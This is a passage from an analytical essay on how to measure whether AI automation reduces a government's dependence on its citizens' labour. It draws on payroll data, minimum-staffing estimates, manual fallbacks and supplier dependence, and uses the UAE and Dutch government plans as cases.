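Nobody regularly publishes figures on the minimum number of staff that agencies need after automation. The available evidence is about which kinds of staff agencies have. Pieroni and Rossello Roig's *AI adoption in bureaucracies* (2026) is the most detailed study and covers American federal agencies from 2019 to 2024.

Pieroni and Rossello Roig took published scores for how exposed each occupation is to AI and averaged them over each agency's employees. They then compared quarterly changes in this average with changes in the agency's mix of jobs. A rise in exposure of one standard deviation went with a fall of 1.42 percentage points in the share of routine jobs and a rise of 1.50 points in the share of expert jobs. In an agency of 10,000 people, that would mean about 142 fewer clerks and manual workers and 150 more professionals and technicians,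 if the total stayed the same. The result held when they allowed for changes in employees' age, education and length of service, and when they used another exposure index.

The study gives each occupation a fixed exposure score, so an agency's average exposure can rise only when its mix of occupations changes. Suppose an agency has 50 clerks with a score of 0.4 and 50 analysts with a score of 0.8, for an average of 0.6. If ten clerks retire and the agency hires ten more analysts, its average exposure rises to 0.64 and its share of routine jobs falls by ten points, even if nobody there has ever used AI. Pieroni and Rossello Roig say that they measure exposure rather than use and that their results do not show cause and effect, so the study does not establish that AI replaced the clerks.

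The study does describe a shift that, if AI speeds it up, could affect how much a state depends on its citizens, because a few specialists can be harder to replace than many clerks, as with the last operators at the Abadan refinery.

An agency could estimate minimum staffing directly by running an automated function for a month with a small team, adding people only when cases pile up or errors exceed an agreed limit. The month should include a software update and a few unusual cases, because an ordinary week may need almost no staff. Like an estimate from a short strike, the trial can miss the effects of neglected work, which take time to appear.

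Such an estimate also has to include people outside the government. Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72 per cent of the fully deployed American AI uses for which agencies gave details. If a benefits office cuts its minimum staffing from 60 officials to 15 but can't run without 20 engineers at a software company, some of its functional dependence has moved to the company. Counting only the 15 officials would overstate the fall in dependence. If the engineers live abroad, though, the government does depend less on its own citizens.

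### Whether people could take the work back

Losing the ability to process claims by hand is stronger evidence that a government has stopped relying on its staff than a high share of decisions made without human help. A ministry could automate 90 per cent of its cases this year and go back to doing them by hand next year if it still had the trained staff. A government that keeps 200 such people ready must think it might need them. If it lets that group disappear and still processes claims, it has stopped relying on them even as a backup.

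A manual fallback can decay without anyone deciding to abolish it. If an office has 100 people who know how to do the work by hand, trains no new ones, and loses a fifth of those remaining each year, it has 33 after five years. The payroll may not fall at all, because the office can hire graduates who have only used the new system. The fallback also depends on readable records. Officials can't calculate a pension by hand if the only copy of a claimant's work history is in a format that only the supplier's software can read.

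A drill is more reliable than the written plan that many organisations have for computer failures, because the plan may list people who have left or procedures that no longer exist. An agency could take a random 500 cases, give them to staff with no access to the automated system, and record how many they complete in a week and how many they get wrong. It should also ask how long a complete restoration would take, since 500 cases are weak evidence of how it would handle half a million. Even a good drill can overstate the agency's ability if the agency chooses its most experienced staff or warns them months ahead.

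The assessment should also cover the supplier. Jack Perschke, who founded an AI company that works with the British government, told Bowie that departments should ask whether they can change or replace a system, and what happens if its price jumps or international politics shifts. He sells a product that would make suppliers easier to swap, so he has an interest in the answer, but the questions are good. Bowie also quotes Anthony Finkelstein, a former government scientific adviser, on an AI pilot that would have required changes to several connected systems. Nobody could say with confidence what those changes would break. An agency in that position might find an AI system as hard to remove as to install.

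A weak fallback doesn't make rulers more independent in every respect. They may have replaced 200 clerks, who could strike, with one company that could switch the service off. But the clerks whom the rulers had some reason to keep content were citizens, and the people who run the company may not be.

### A record for one function

The information for one function fits on a single sheet, which officials can fill in every year. These are invented figures for housing benefit claims:

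| | 2024 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases decided per year | 500,000 | 520,000 |
| Share of cases decided unaided | 30% | 80% |
| Share of unaided decisions overturned | 4% | 2% |
| People able to run the function by hand | 220 | 45 |
| Days to restore it by hand | 5 | 90 |
| Supplier | Government's own software team | One foreign company |

The number of unaided decisions rises from 150,000 to 416,000. The share overturned on appeal falls by half, but the number overturned rises from 6,000 to 8,320 because there are so many more decisions. The share may have fallen because the system improved or because fewer people appealed, which could easily happen if the agency sends its notices to accounts that nobody reads. To find out, the agency would have to recheck a random sample of decisions, and it should record the result beside the share overturned on appeal.

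The last three rows are the most worrying. In 2024 the benefits staff could have taken over the function within a working week. By 2028 only 45 people know how, and they would need three months to get it running while claimants waited. This change would not be visible in the payroll if it were 600 people in both years.

The agency should define a "case" the same way every year. If it starts counting each change of address as a decision, it can raise its unaided share without automating any more claims. The sheet should also record whether the 45 people work for the government now or would have to return from retirement or other jobs. In Iran in 1978, retired oil workers managed to restart only one unit of a refinery.

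### Combining functions

Governments have many functions, and it is natural to want one figure for all of them. A weighted average multiplies each function's unaided share by a weight for its importance and adds up the results. For a government with four functions, it might look like this:

| Function | Weight | Unaided share | Weight × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Taxes | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
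| Permits | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Policing | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| All four | 1.0 | | 0.45 |

The weighted average is 0.45. The weights are a matter of judgement, and equal weights would give 0.5, so anyone who publishes such a figure should also publish the weights and keep them fixed from year to year.

A worse problem is that an average lets automation in one function make up for its absence in another. Suppose the government automates every decision on benefits, taxes and permits, and leaves policing as it is. The average rises to 0.73, which makes people look nearly unnecessary even though officers still have to approve nine policing decisions out of ten. Automating the other functions wouldn't protect the rulers if the police stayed at home during an uprising.

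The same rise in the average can therefore mean very different things for rulers. The average goes from 0.45 to 0.6 if the unaided share for taxes rises from 0.5 to 0.875, or if the share for policing rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The change in taxes leaves the rulers needing their police as much as before, whereas the change in policing may remove much of their reason to worry about whether officers will obey.

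The lowest unaided share among the functions that rulers can't do without is probably a better measure of functional dependence than the average share. Here the lowest is policing, at 0.1. Which functions rulers can't do without depends on the state. A government that relies on taxes can't go long without collecting them, while one with income from oil or gas can manage for much longer, as Myanmar's junta did.

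The lowest share is also limited, because it measures how many decisions need a person but not how many people the government needs to make them. Suppose surveillance software and drones let a government cut its police force from 50,000 officers to 2,000, who still approve nine decisions in ten. The unaided share of policing stays at 0.1, but the government could pay 2,000 people extremely well, watch them closely, and recruit them all from families it trusts, which it could hardly do with 50,000.

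## Reading payroll and automation together

A government that automates half its work may then employ fewer citizens, the same number or more. Suppose a Gulf ministry employs 6,000 citizens and 4,000 foreigners, but its work needs only 5,000 people, of whom 2,000 are citizens. Over a few years, AI takes over half of the needed work, spread evenly across the jobs of citizens and foreigners, while the ministry hires 500 more citizens.

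| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens on staff | 6,000 | 6,500 |
| Foreigners on staff | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Total headcount | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| Citizens whose work is needed | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Foreigners whose work is needed | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Needed citizens as a share of citizen staff | 33% | 15% |

The headcount rises by 5 per cent, while the number of citizens whose work the ministry needs falls by half, so a reader who saw only the payroll would get the direction of change wrong. A reader who saw only the automation figure wouldn't know that the ministry now pays 5,500 citizens whose work it doesn't need, up from 4,000. If it pays them to keep the peace, its political dependence on citizens has probably grown.

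Real estimates would be much less exact. Suppose the state needed 1,500 citizens before automation by one benchmark and 3,000 by another, and AI has since taken over 20 to 50 per cent of their work. The state could still need anywhere from 750 to 2,400 citizens, which overlaps with the earlier range of 1,500 to 3,000. But whichever benchmark is right, the number has fallen by 20 to 50 per cent. Researchers can therefore be more confident that the number has fallen than about how many citizens are still needed, provided they use the same benchmark in both years.

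Functional dependence may also have fallen by less than the number of needed citizens, if the 1,000 who remain are hard to replace.

### Four combinations

A payroll can rise or fall while automation rises or stays flat. Automation here should mean one of the stronger measures among the five, such as the share of unaided decisions or minimum staffing, rather than a count of AI systems.

| Payroll | Automation | Likely reading | Rival explanation | Evidence that would separate them |
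|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Machines do more of the needed work while the government adds surplus jobs | Demand for services is growing faster than machines can meet it | Number of cases, backlogs, and what the new staff do all day |
| Rising | Flat | The government provides more services and needs more people | It is hiring to calm unrest or reward supporters | Output per new employee, and whether hiring followed protests |
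| Falling | Rising | Machines are replacing staff whose work was needed | The government has dropped services or given the work to contractors | Quality of service, spending on contractors, minimum staffing |
| Falling | Flat | A tight budget is forcing cuts | Rulers fear a revolt less, so they buy less support | Whether the payroll also falls when revenue is high |

When payroll and automation rise together, the likely reading suits a rentier state. In a country that pays its officials out of taxes, the rival explanation is often better, partly because AI can create work for governments. Reid describes a study in which Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin and colleagues documented 84 cases in 11 countries of "agentic flooding", their term for a surge of complaints, court claims and other requests that people produce with AI. If an office automates half of its replies but receives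 three times as many letters, it needs more people. Its records would show the extra letters, whereas the Gulf ministry's caseload would not explain its hiring.

The rival explanation for payroll falling while automation stays flat is that rulers hire fewer people as a revolt becomes less likely to succeed, as one model predicts.

### The United Arab Emirates

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that agentic AI would transform half of the government's sectors, services and processes within two years. Agentic AI systems carry out tasks by themselves instead of only answering questions. Sheikh Mohammed called AI an executive partner in government, as Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap* (2026).

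The cabinet approved a fuller strategy in late November. Its targets are to train 80,000 federal employees, at least halve the time government operations take, improve the quality and accuracy of the government's output by 90 per cent, and run at least 90 per cent of its agentic systems on secure government infrastructure. The cabinet also endorsed FedAI, a platform that gives federal bodies access to AI models and lets them share tools. Two days later the government named FedAI's first 17 partners.

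Gokulan lists no targets for the number of jobs to cut or create. Ministers' statements about staff have mostly concerned skills. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) quotes no minister on job losses. It reports that Ohood Al Roumi, who chairs the federal human resources authority, said the training would prepare the workforce for future needs. The courses are for everyone from ministers to new recruits, according to Al Bayan's *The UAE Redraws Government Work with AI* (2026). This suggests that the government expects to keep employing and hiring people, but training people to use AI agents doesn't show that they will still be needed to operate those agents in three years.

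All of this describes what the government intends to do. As signs of progress, Al Bayan gives two national figures: 70.1 per cent of working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft, and more than 80 per cent of employees regularly use AI tools at work, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Both figures would include an accountant in a private bank who asks a chatbot for help, so neither measures how much of the government's work AI does.

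The government could also meet several of its targets without needing its citizens' work any less. Suppose a permit takes ten days to issue but only one hour of an official's time, because the application spends nearly all of those days in a queue. If AI sorts the queue and halves the total time to five days, an official still spends an hour on every permit. Automating half of all services may likewise remove only a small share of the work. If a government automates the 50 least used of its 100 services, these might cover 3 per cent of its cases.

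The accuracy target is harder to interpret. If officials already get 95 per cent of cases right, accuracy can't rise by 90 per cent. Errors could fall by 90 per cent, from 5 in 100 cases to 1 in 200, and that would be a meaningful result if the government published the error rate before and after.

The government may already have the most useful data. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said in October that a federal "control tower" records what AI agents do and how they reach decisions, and that AI systems and employees continuously audit these records (Khalil, 2026, *Omar Al Olama*). An audit after a decision is different from an official's approval before it. If the control tower logs every case, the government could calculate the unaided share. Outsiders would learn more from that number, published every year for each service, than from all the targets together.

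It would still have to appear beside figures on staff. Suppose a federal authority renews a million documents a year, and publishes the following:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals decided unaided | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Citizens on staff | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Citizens needed to keep renewals going | 300 | 60 |
| Days to go back to renewing by hand | 10 | 120 |

These invented figures would be strong evidence that the authority's functional dependence on citizens had fallen, even though it employed more of them. If the third row had stayed at 300, the same rise in unaided renewals would be much weaker evidence, because the machines might have taken over only the easy cases while the authority still needed its 300 citizens to operate.

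Payroll figures for the UAE also need to include the governments of the seven emirates. Otherwise, a citizen's move from a federal ministry to a department in Dubai would appear as a lost public job. Some Emiratis also describe a push into private jobs. If it succeeds, the public payroll could fall for reasons that have little to do with AI.

### The Netherlands

The Dutch central government intends to shrink its payroll while using more AI. On 26 October 2026 Eric van der Burg, the minister responsible for making government more effective, sent parliament the *Voortgangsbrief Slagvaardige Overheid* (2026), a progress report on making the state simpler, smarter and smaller. The government expects to have about 25,000 fewer full-time jobs by 2035. Central government had 160,016 full-time equivalents at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Plan Estimates 25,000 Fewer Central-Government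 FTEs* (2026), so the cut would be about 15.6 per cent.

Stan (2026) reports in *Dutch government jobs* that the plan exempts police and defence, among other areas. Ministries, inspectorates and the agencies that carry out policy face the largest cuts, and some departments could lose 45 or even 60 per cent of their staff. The government expects to save €900 million in 2027, rising to €3.5 billion a year from 2035. The final figure works out at €140,000 for each of the 25,000 jobs, which is probably more than the average civil servant costs, so some of the saving must come from elsewhere, such as selling buildings, standardising computer systems and having two employees share each desk.

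The cuts would reverse only part of the recent growth. Central government had 113,532 full-time equivalents in 2018, according to official figures given to the Tweede Kamer, and grew by 41 per cent over the next seven years. Losing 25,000 would still leave it 19 per cent larger than in 2018. Van der Burg (2026) told parliament in May that the growth had come partly from extra tasks, including the energy transition, reducing nitrogen pollution and compensating people the state had wronged. One of the compensation schemes is for parents caught up in the childcare benefits scandal, so a faulty automated system can add to the payroll years later.

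AI's part in the plan is still vague. The government will set out its goals for AI and the savings it expects in the first quarter of 2027. Parliament has passed non-binding motions calling for AI to raise government productivity by 20 per cent. Some AI projects have already started, but AI seems unlikely to produce most of the €900 million due in 2027, since the government will only settle its goals early that year. Van der Burg expects the biggest gains from simpler policies with fewer exceptions, according to Dagblad010's *Aantal rijksambtenaren moet komende jaren met 25.000 dalen* (2026).

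He also admits that efficiency won't be enough and that "some choices will have to be made" about what the government should do less or stop doing (Darroch, *Van der Burg plans to use more AI*, 2026). If an inspectorate loses 40 per cent of its staff and makes 40 per cent fewer inspections, its payroll has fallen without any machine taking over the work. Researchers will need figures on inspections, waiting times and errors from before the cuts to tell this apart from automation.

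#### Objections to the plan

Much of the criticism concerns whether the cuts will happen at all. EenVandaag's *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?* (2026) reports that every cabinet since Ruud Lubbers became prime minister in 1982 has wanted to cut the civil service. Frits van der Meer, an emeritus professor who studied public services, told the programme that such plans sound good but don't necessarily work. Marieke Blom, chief economist of the bank ING, made a similar point to Reid, saying that governments have hired again after earlier cuts and that complaints people file with AI could create new work.

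Tom Lash, a journalist who covers the government for De Correspondent, argues in NPO Radio 1's *Aantal ambtenaren moet binnen tien jaar met 25 duizend dalen* that ministers should work out where the state can be more efficient before they cut the budget. This is a strong objection to cutting first, because a budget cut by itself doesn't help a department find out which of its jobs are needed. A manager who has to save 20 per cent may just not replace the people who happen to leave.

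The tax office and the employee insurance agency UWV are unlikely to be spared job cuts, although both are already under strain. Joop's *Eric van der Burg (VVD) wil minder transparante overheid* points out that the tax office often fails to collect everything it is owed because it lacks staff, and that people wait a long time for UWV to reassess their disability claims. Joop is an opinion site, and its claim that one in five jobs will go is too high, but the shortages are a serious problem for the plan. Cutting tax inspectors who bring in more money than they cost would not save money.

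Unions may also resist. According to an AI-generated summary above Reid's article, they could make the cuts hard to carry out. The summary doesn't mention any specific union, so it is weak evidence of how much opposition there will be.

#### Why a smaller Dutch payroll means something different

The Dutch state would still need its citizens after the cuts because it depends on their taxes. If an official in The Hague leaves for a job at an insurance company, the government no longer needs her to process permits, but it still needs the tax on her new salary. An Emirati who makes the same move pays no personal income tax. For many Emiratis, the public job is a large part of why the state needs them, so losing it matters more.

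Dutch voters can also punish a government that cuts something they value, and members of parliament are already pressing ministers on their behalf. On 5 November, Moorman, Abdi and colleagues (2026), in *De Voortgangsbrief Slagvaardige Overheid*, asked whether the education ministry's staff budget would fall by 30 per cent, as a newspaper had reported, and how that would affect the ministry's work. In a debate on 1 December, the parties PRO and 50PLUS objected to cuts that would harm public services, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer wil efficiëntere overheid, maar wat betekent dat?* (2026). Most of parliament wanted a more effective government, although several members said they didn't know what that meant. These objections carry more force because the cabinet has no majority of its own.

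Joop quotes the newspaper de Volkskrant as saying that earlier cuts failed partly because parliament is far quicker to ask ministers to do more than to do less. This is evidence that elected politicians keep pushing the government to provide things, whether or not the state needs the people who receive them.

These ties could weaken too. If AI replaced much of the private workforce, wages would yield less tax, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Voting also works better when people can find out what their government is doing. Van der Burg wants to tighten the freedom of information law, arguing that many requests are too broad to answer. A government that automated its decisions, cut its staff and released fewer documents would be harder for voters to hold to account than one could tell from the payroll figures alone. The Dutch plan is far from that, but the information law deserves as much attention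 as the 25,000 jobs.

### Work that moves outside the payroll

A payroll can fall because contractors have taken over the work. Suppose a department with 1,000 civil servants and 150 contractors cuts 200 civil servants and hires another 150 contractors. Its payroll falls by 20 per cent, but the number of people doing its work falls by only about 4 per cent, from 1,150 to 1,100. If the department also introduced an AI system that year, someone looking only at the payroll could wrongly credit the system with replacing 200 people.

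Contractor spending that rises as the payroll falls is the sign to look for. This is fairly easy to check in the Netherlands, where a public dashboard, updated twice a year, shows each ministry's external hiring. The Dutch interior ministry's *Vernieuwing van de rijksdienst* (2026) reports that the external share fell from 15.4 per cent at the end of 2024 to 13.1 per cent at the end of 2025. The number of full-time equivalents rose by 2 per cent in 2025, after rising by 6 per cent in 2024.

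Some of that 2 per cent may be former contractors. The government told the Tweede Kamer (2025) that it could reduce external hiring by turning contractors into civil servants, which might increase the official number of staff. Payroll changes can therefore mislead in either direction, and a payroll can grow without the state needing more people. Van der Burg wants to cut staff and contractors at the same time, according to *Staatssecretaris Eric van der Burg* (Van Trigt, 2026). If both fall without services getting worse, the case that the government needs fewer people will be much stronger.

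AI suppliers don't show up in a count of contractors, because a government pays them for software rather than for people's time. Of the nine companies that will train the UAE's federal employees, five are foreign: Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture. FedAI's 17 partners may give the government some choice, but even a large group of partners can share a weakness. For example, if 14 of 20 automated services used the same underlying model, a fault in it or a dispute with its owner could stop all 14.

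The UAE intends to run at least 90 per cent of its systems on government infrastructure, which would protect them against a supplier that switches off its servers. But the infrastructure doesn't provide anyone who can repair the model or keep it up to date. The remaining systems, up to 10 per cent, could include the most important ones, so the government would need to list them.

The Dutch government says it will favour Dutch and European suppliers. Reid notes that few of the most advanced models come from Europe, so this may mean accepting weaker models and keeping more staff to do the work those models can't. If a supplier's engineers are Dutch, the government still depends on citizens, but on a few hundred at a software company instead of thousands of officials.

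A good way to measure dependence on suppliers is to estimate how long it would take to move each function to another supplier, then test the estimate on one function.

### Officials who only click "approve"

A government might keep people in the process for appearances. In the ministry at the start of this section, suppose managers assign 1,000 of the 5,500 surplus citizens to approve the machine's decisions, and they never reject one. The unaided share drops to zero because an official has approved every case, and the number of needed citizens seems to return to 2,000. By both measures, the ministry would appear to depend on its citizens as much as it did before it bought the software.

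Whether the state really depends on the 1,000 approvers is determined by who can change the rule that requires their approval. If they went on strike, decisions would stop only until the rule was changed. A ruler who governs by decree could change it in an afternoon, so the time needed to replace the approvers is close to zero. In the Netherlands, a minister might have to change a law and persuade a parliament in which the cabinet has no majority, and a court could overturn decisions that officials hadn't properly made. Approvers who don't improve decisions can therefore have some leverage in one country and almost none in another.

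Computer logs, tests with deliberate mistakes, and staff absences can all expose nominal approval. If half the approvers are on holiday in August and the others approve twice as many cases per hour with no change in the number they reject, they probably aren't checking much.

Keeping people in such jobs may be a deliberate and popular policy. France has introduced an AI assistant for all public employees, and Reid reports that its government will not accept AI that replaces civil servants. If a government promises in advance to keep its staff, a stable payroll is no evidence that it still needs them, though French officials may well go on doing useful work.

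### Old software with a new label

The wording of the UAE's target has changed several times in ways that matter. In June the cabinet affairs minister, Mohammad Al Gergawi, spoke of moving half of the government's operations to models "supported by" agentic AI, according to Emarat Al Youm's *Al Gergawi* (2026). Al Bayan described models that execute and direct their own work. Al Olama said in October that AI agents would deliver half of federal services. By late November, the wording in Ata's report was "supported by" again.

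A service in which an AI agent drafts a letter and an official makes the decision would count under Al Gergawi's wording but not under Al Bayan's. A government could therefore reach 50 per cent on the looser definition while its officials still made every decision.

A government could also relabel existing automation and count it as transformation. Suppose 30 of its 100 services have run automatically on fixed rules for ten years. It relabels them as agentic AI, adds a chatbot to another 20, and announces that it has transformed half its services, although these changes have not made anyone's job less necessary.

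When services are merely relabelled as AI, the number of AI services jumps while the unaided share, staff hours per case and minimum staffing stay the same. To detect this, researchers need a list of services from before the programme began, showing how each one made its decisions. The UAE announced its target in April 2026, so a list made in 2028 would be too late unless the government had kept good records. An accurate list would probably also make the programme look less impressive, since some of the most useful automation in any government is old and routine.

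### When foreigners lose their jobs first

The number of citizens the ministry needed fell by half because AI took work evenly from citizens and foreigners. A Gulf government might well prefer to let the foreigners go, because it owes them very little politically.

Suppose AI takes over the same 2,500 needed jobs, but foreigners hold all of them, and the ministry ends those people's contracts. It still hires the 500 extra citizens. The staff falls from 10,000 to 8,000, made up of 6,500 citizens and 1,500 foreigners. The ministry still needs 2,000 citizens, but they now do 80 per cent of the work that requires people, up from 40 per cent.

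In this version, the ministry needs as many citizens as ever and has fewer foreigners who could stand in for them during a strike, even though its payroll falls by a fifth and machines do half the work. The payroll and automation figures alone would wrongly suggest that it needs its citizens less. Avoiding that mistake requires figures that separate citizens from foreigners within each function and estimate how many of each are needed. A national total would not be enough, because foreigners might be leaving the ministries while others arrived to work for the state's contractors.

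The UAE has not publicly indicated whose work AI will take over first, but Ata reports that the new training partnerships are meant to build expertise among Emirati employees in particular. If those employees end up running and correcting the AI agents, and the foreign professionals who used to do the work go home, the federal government could automate a great deal yet rely more on a small group of its own citizens.
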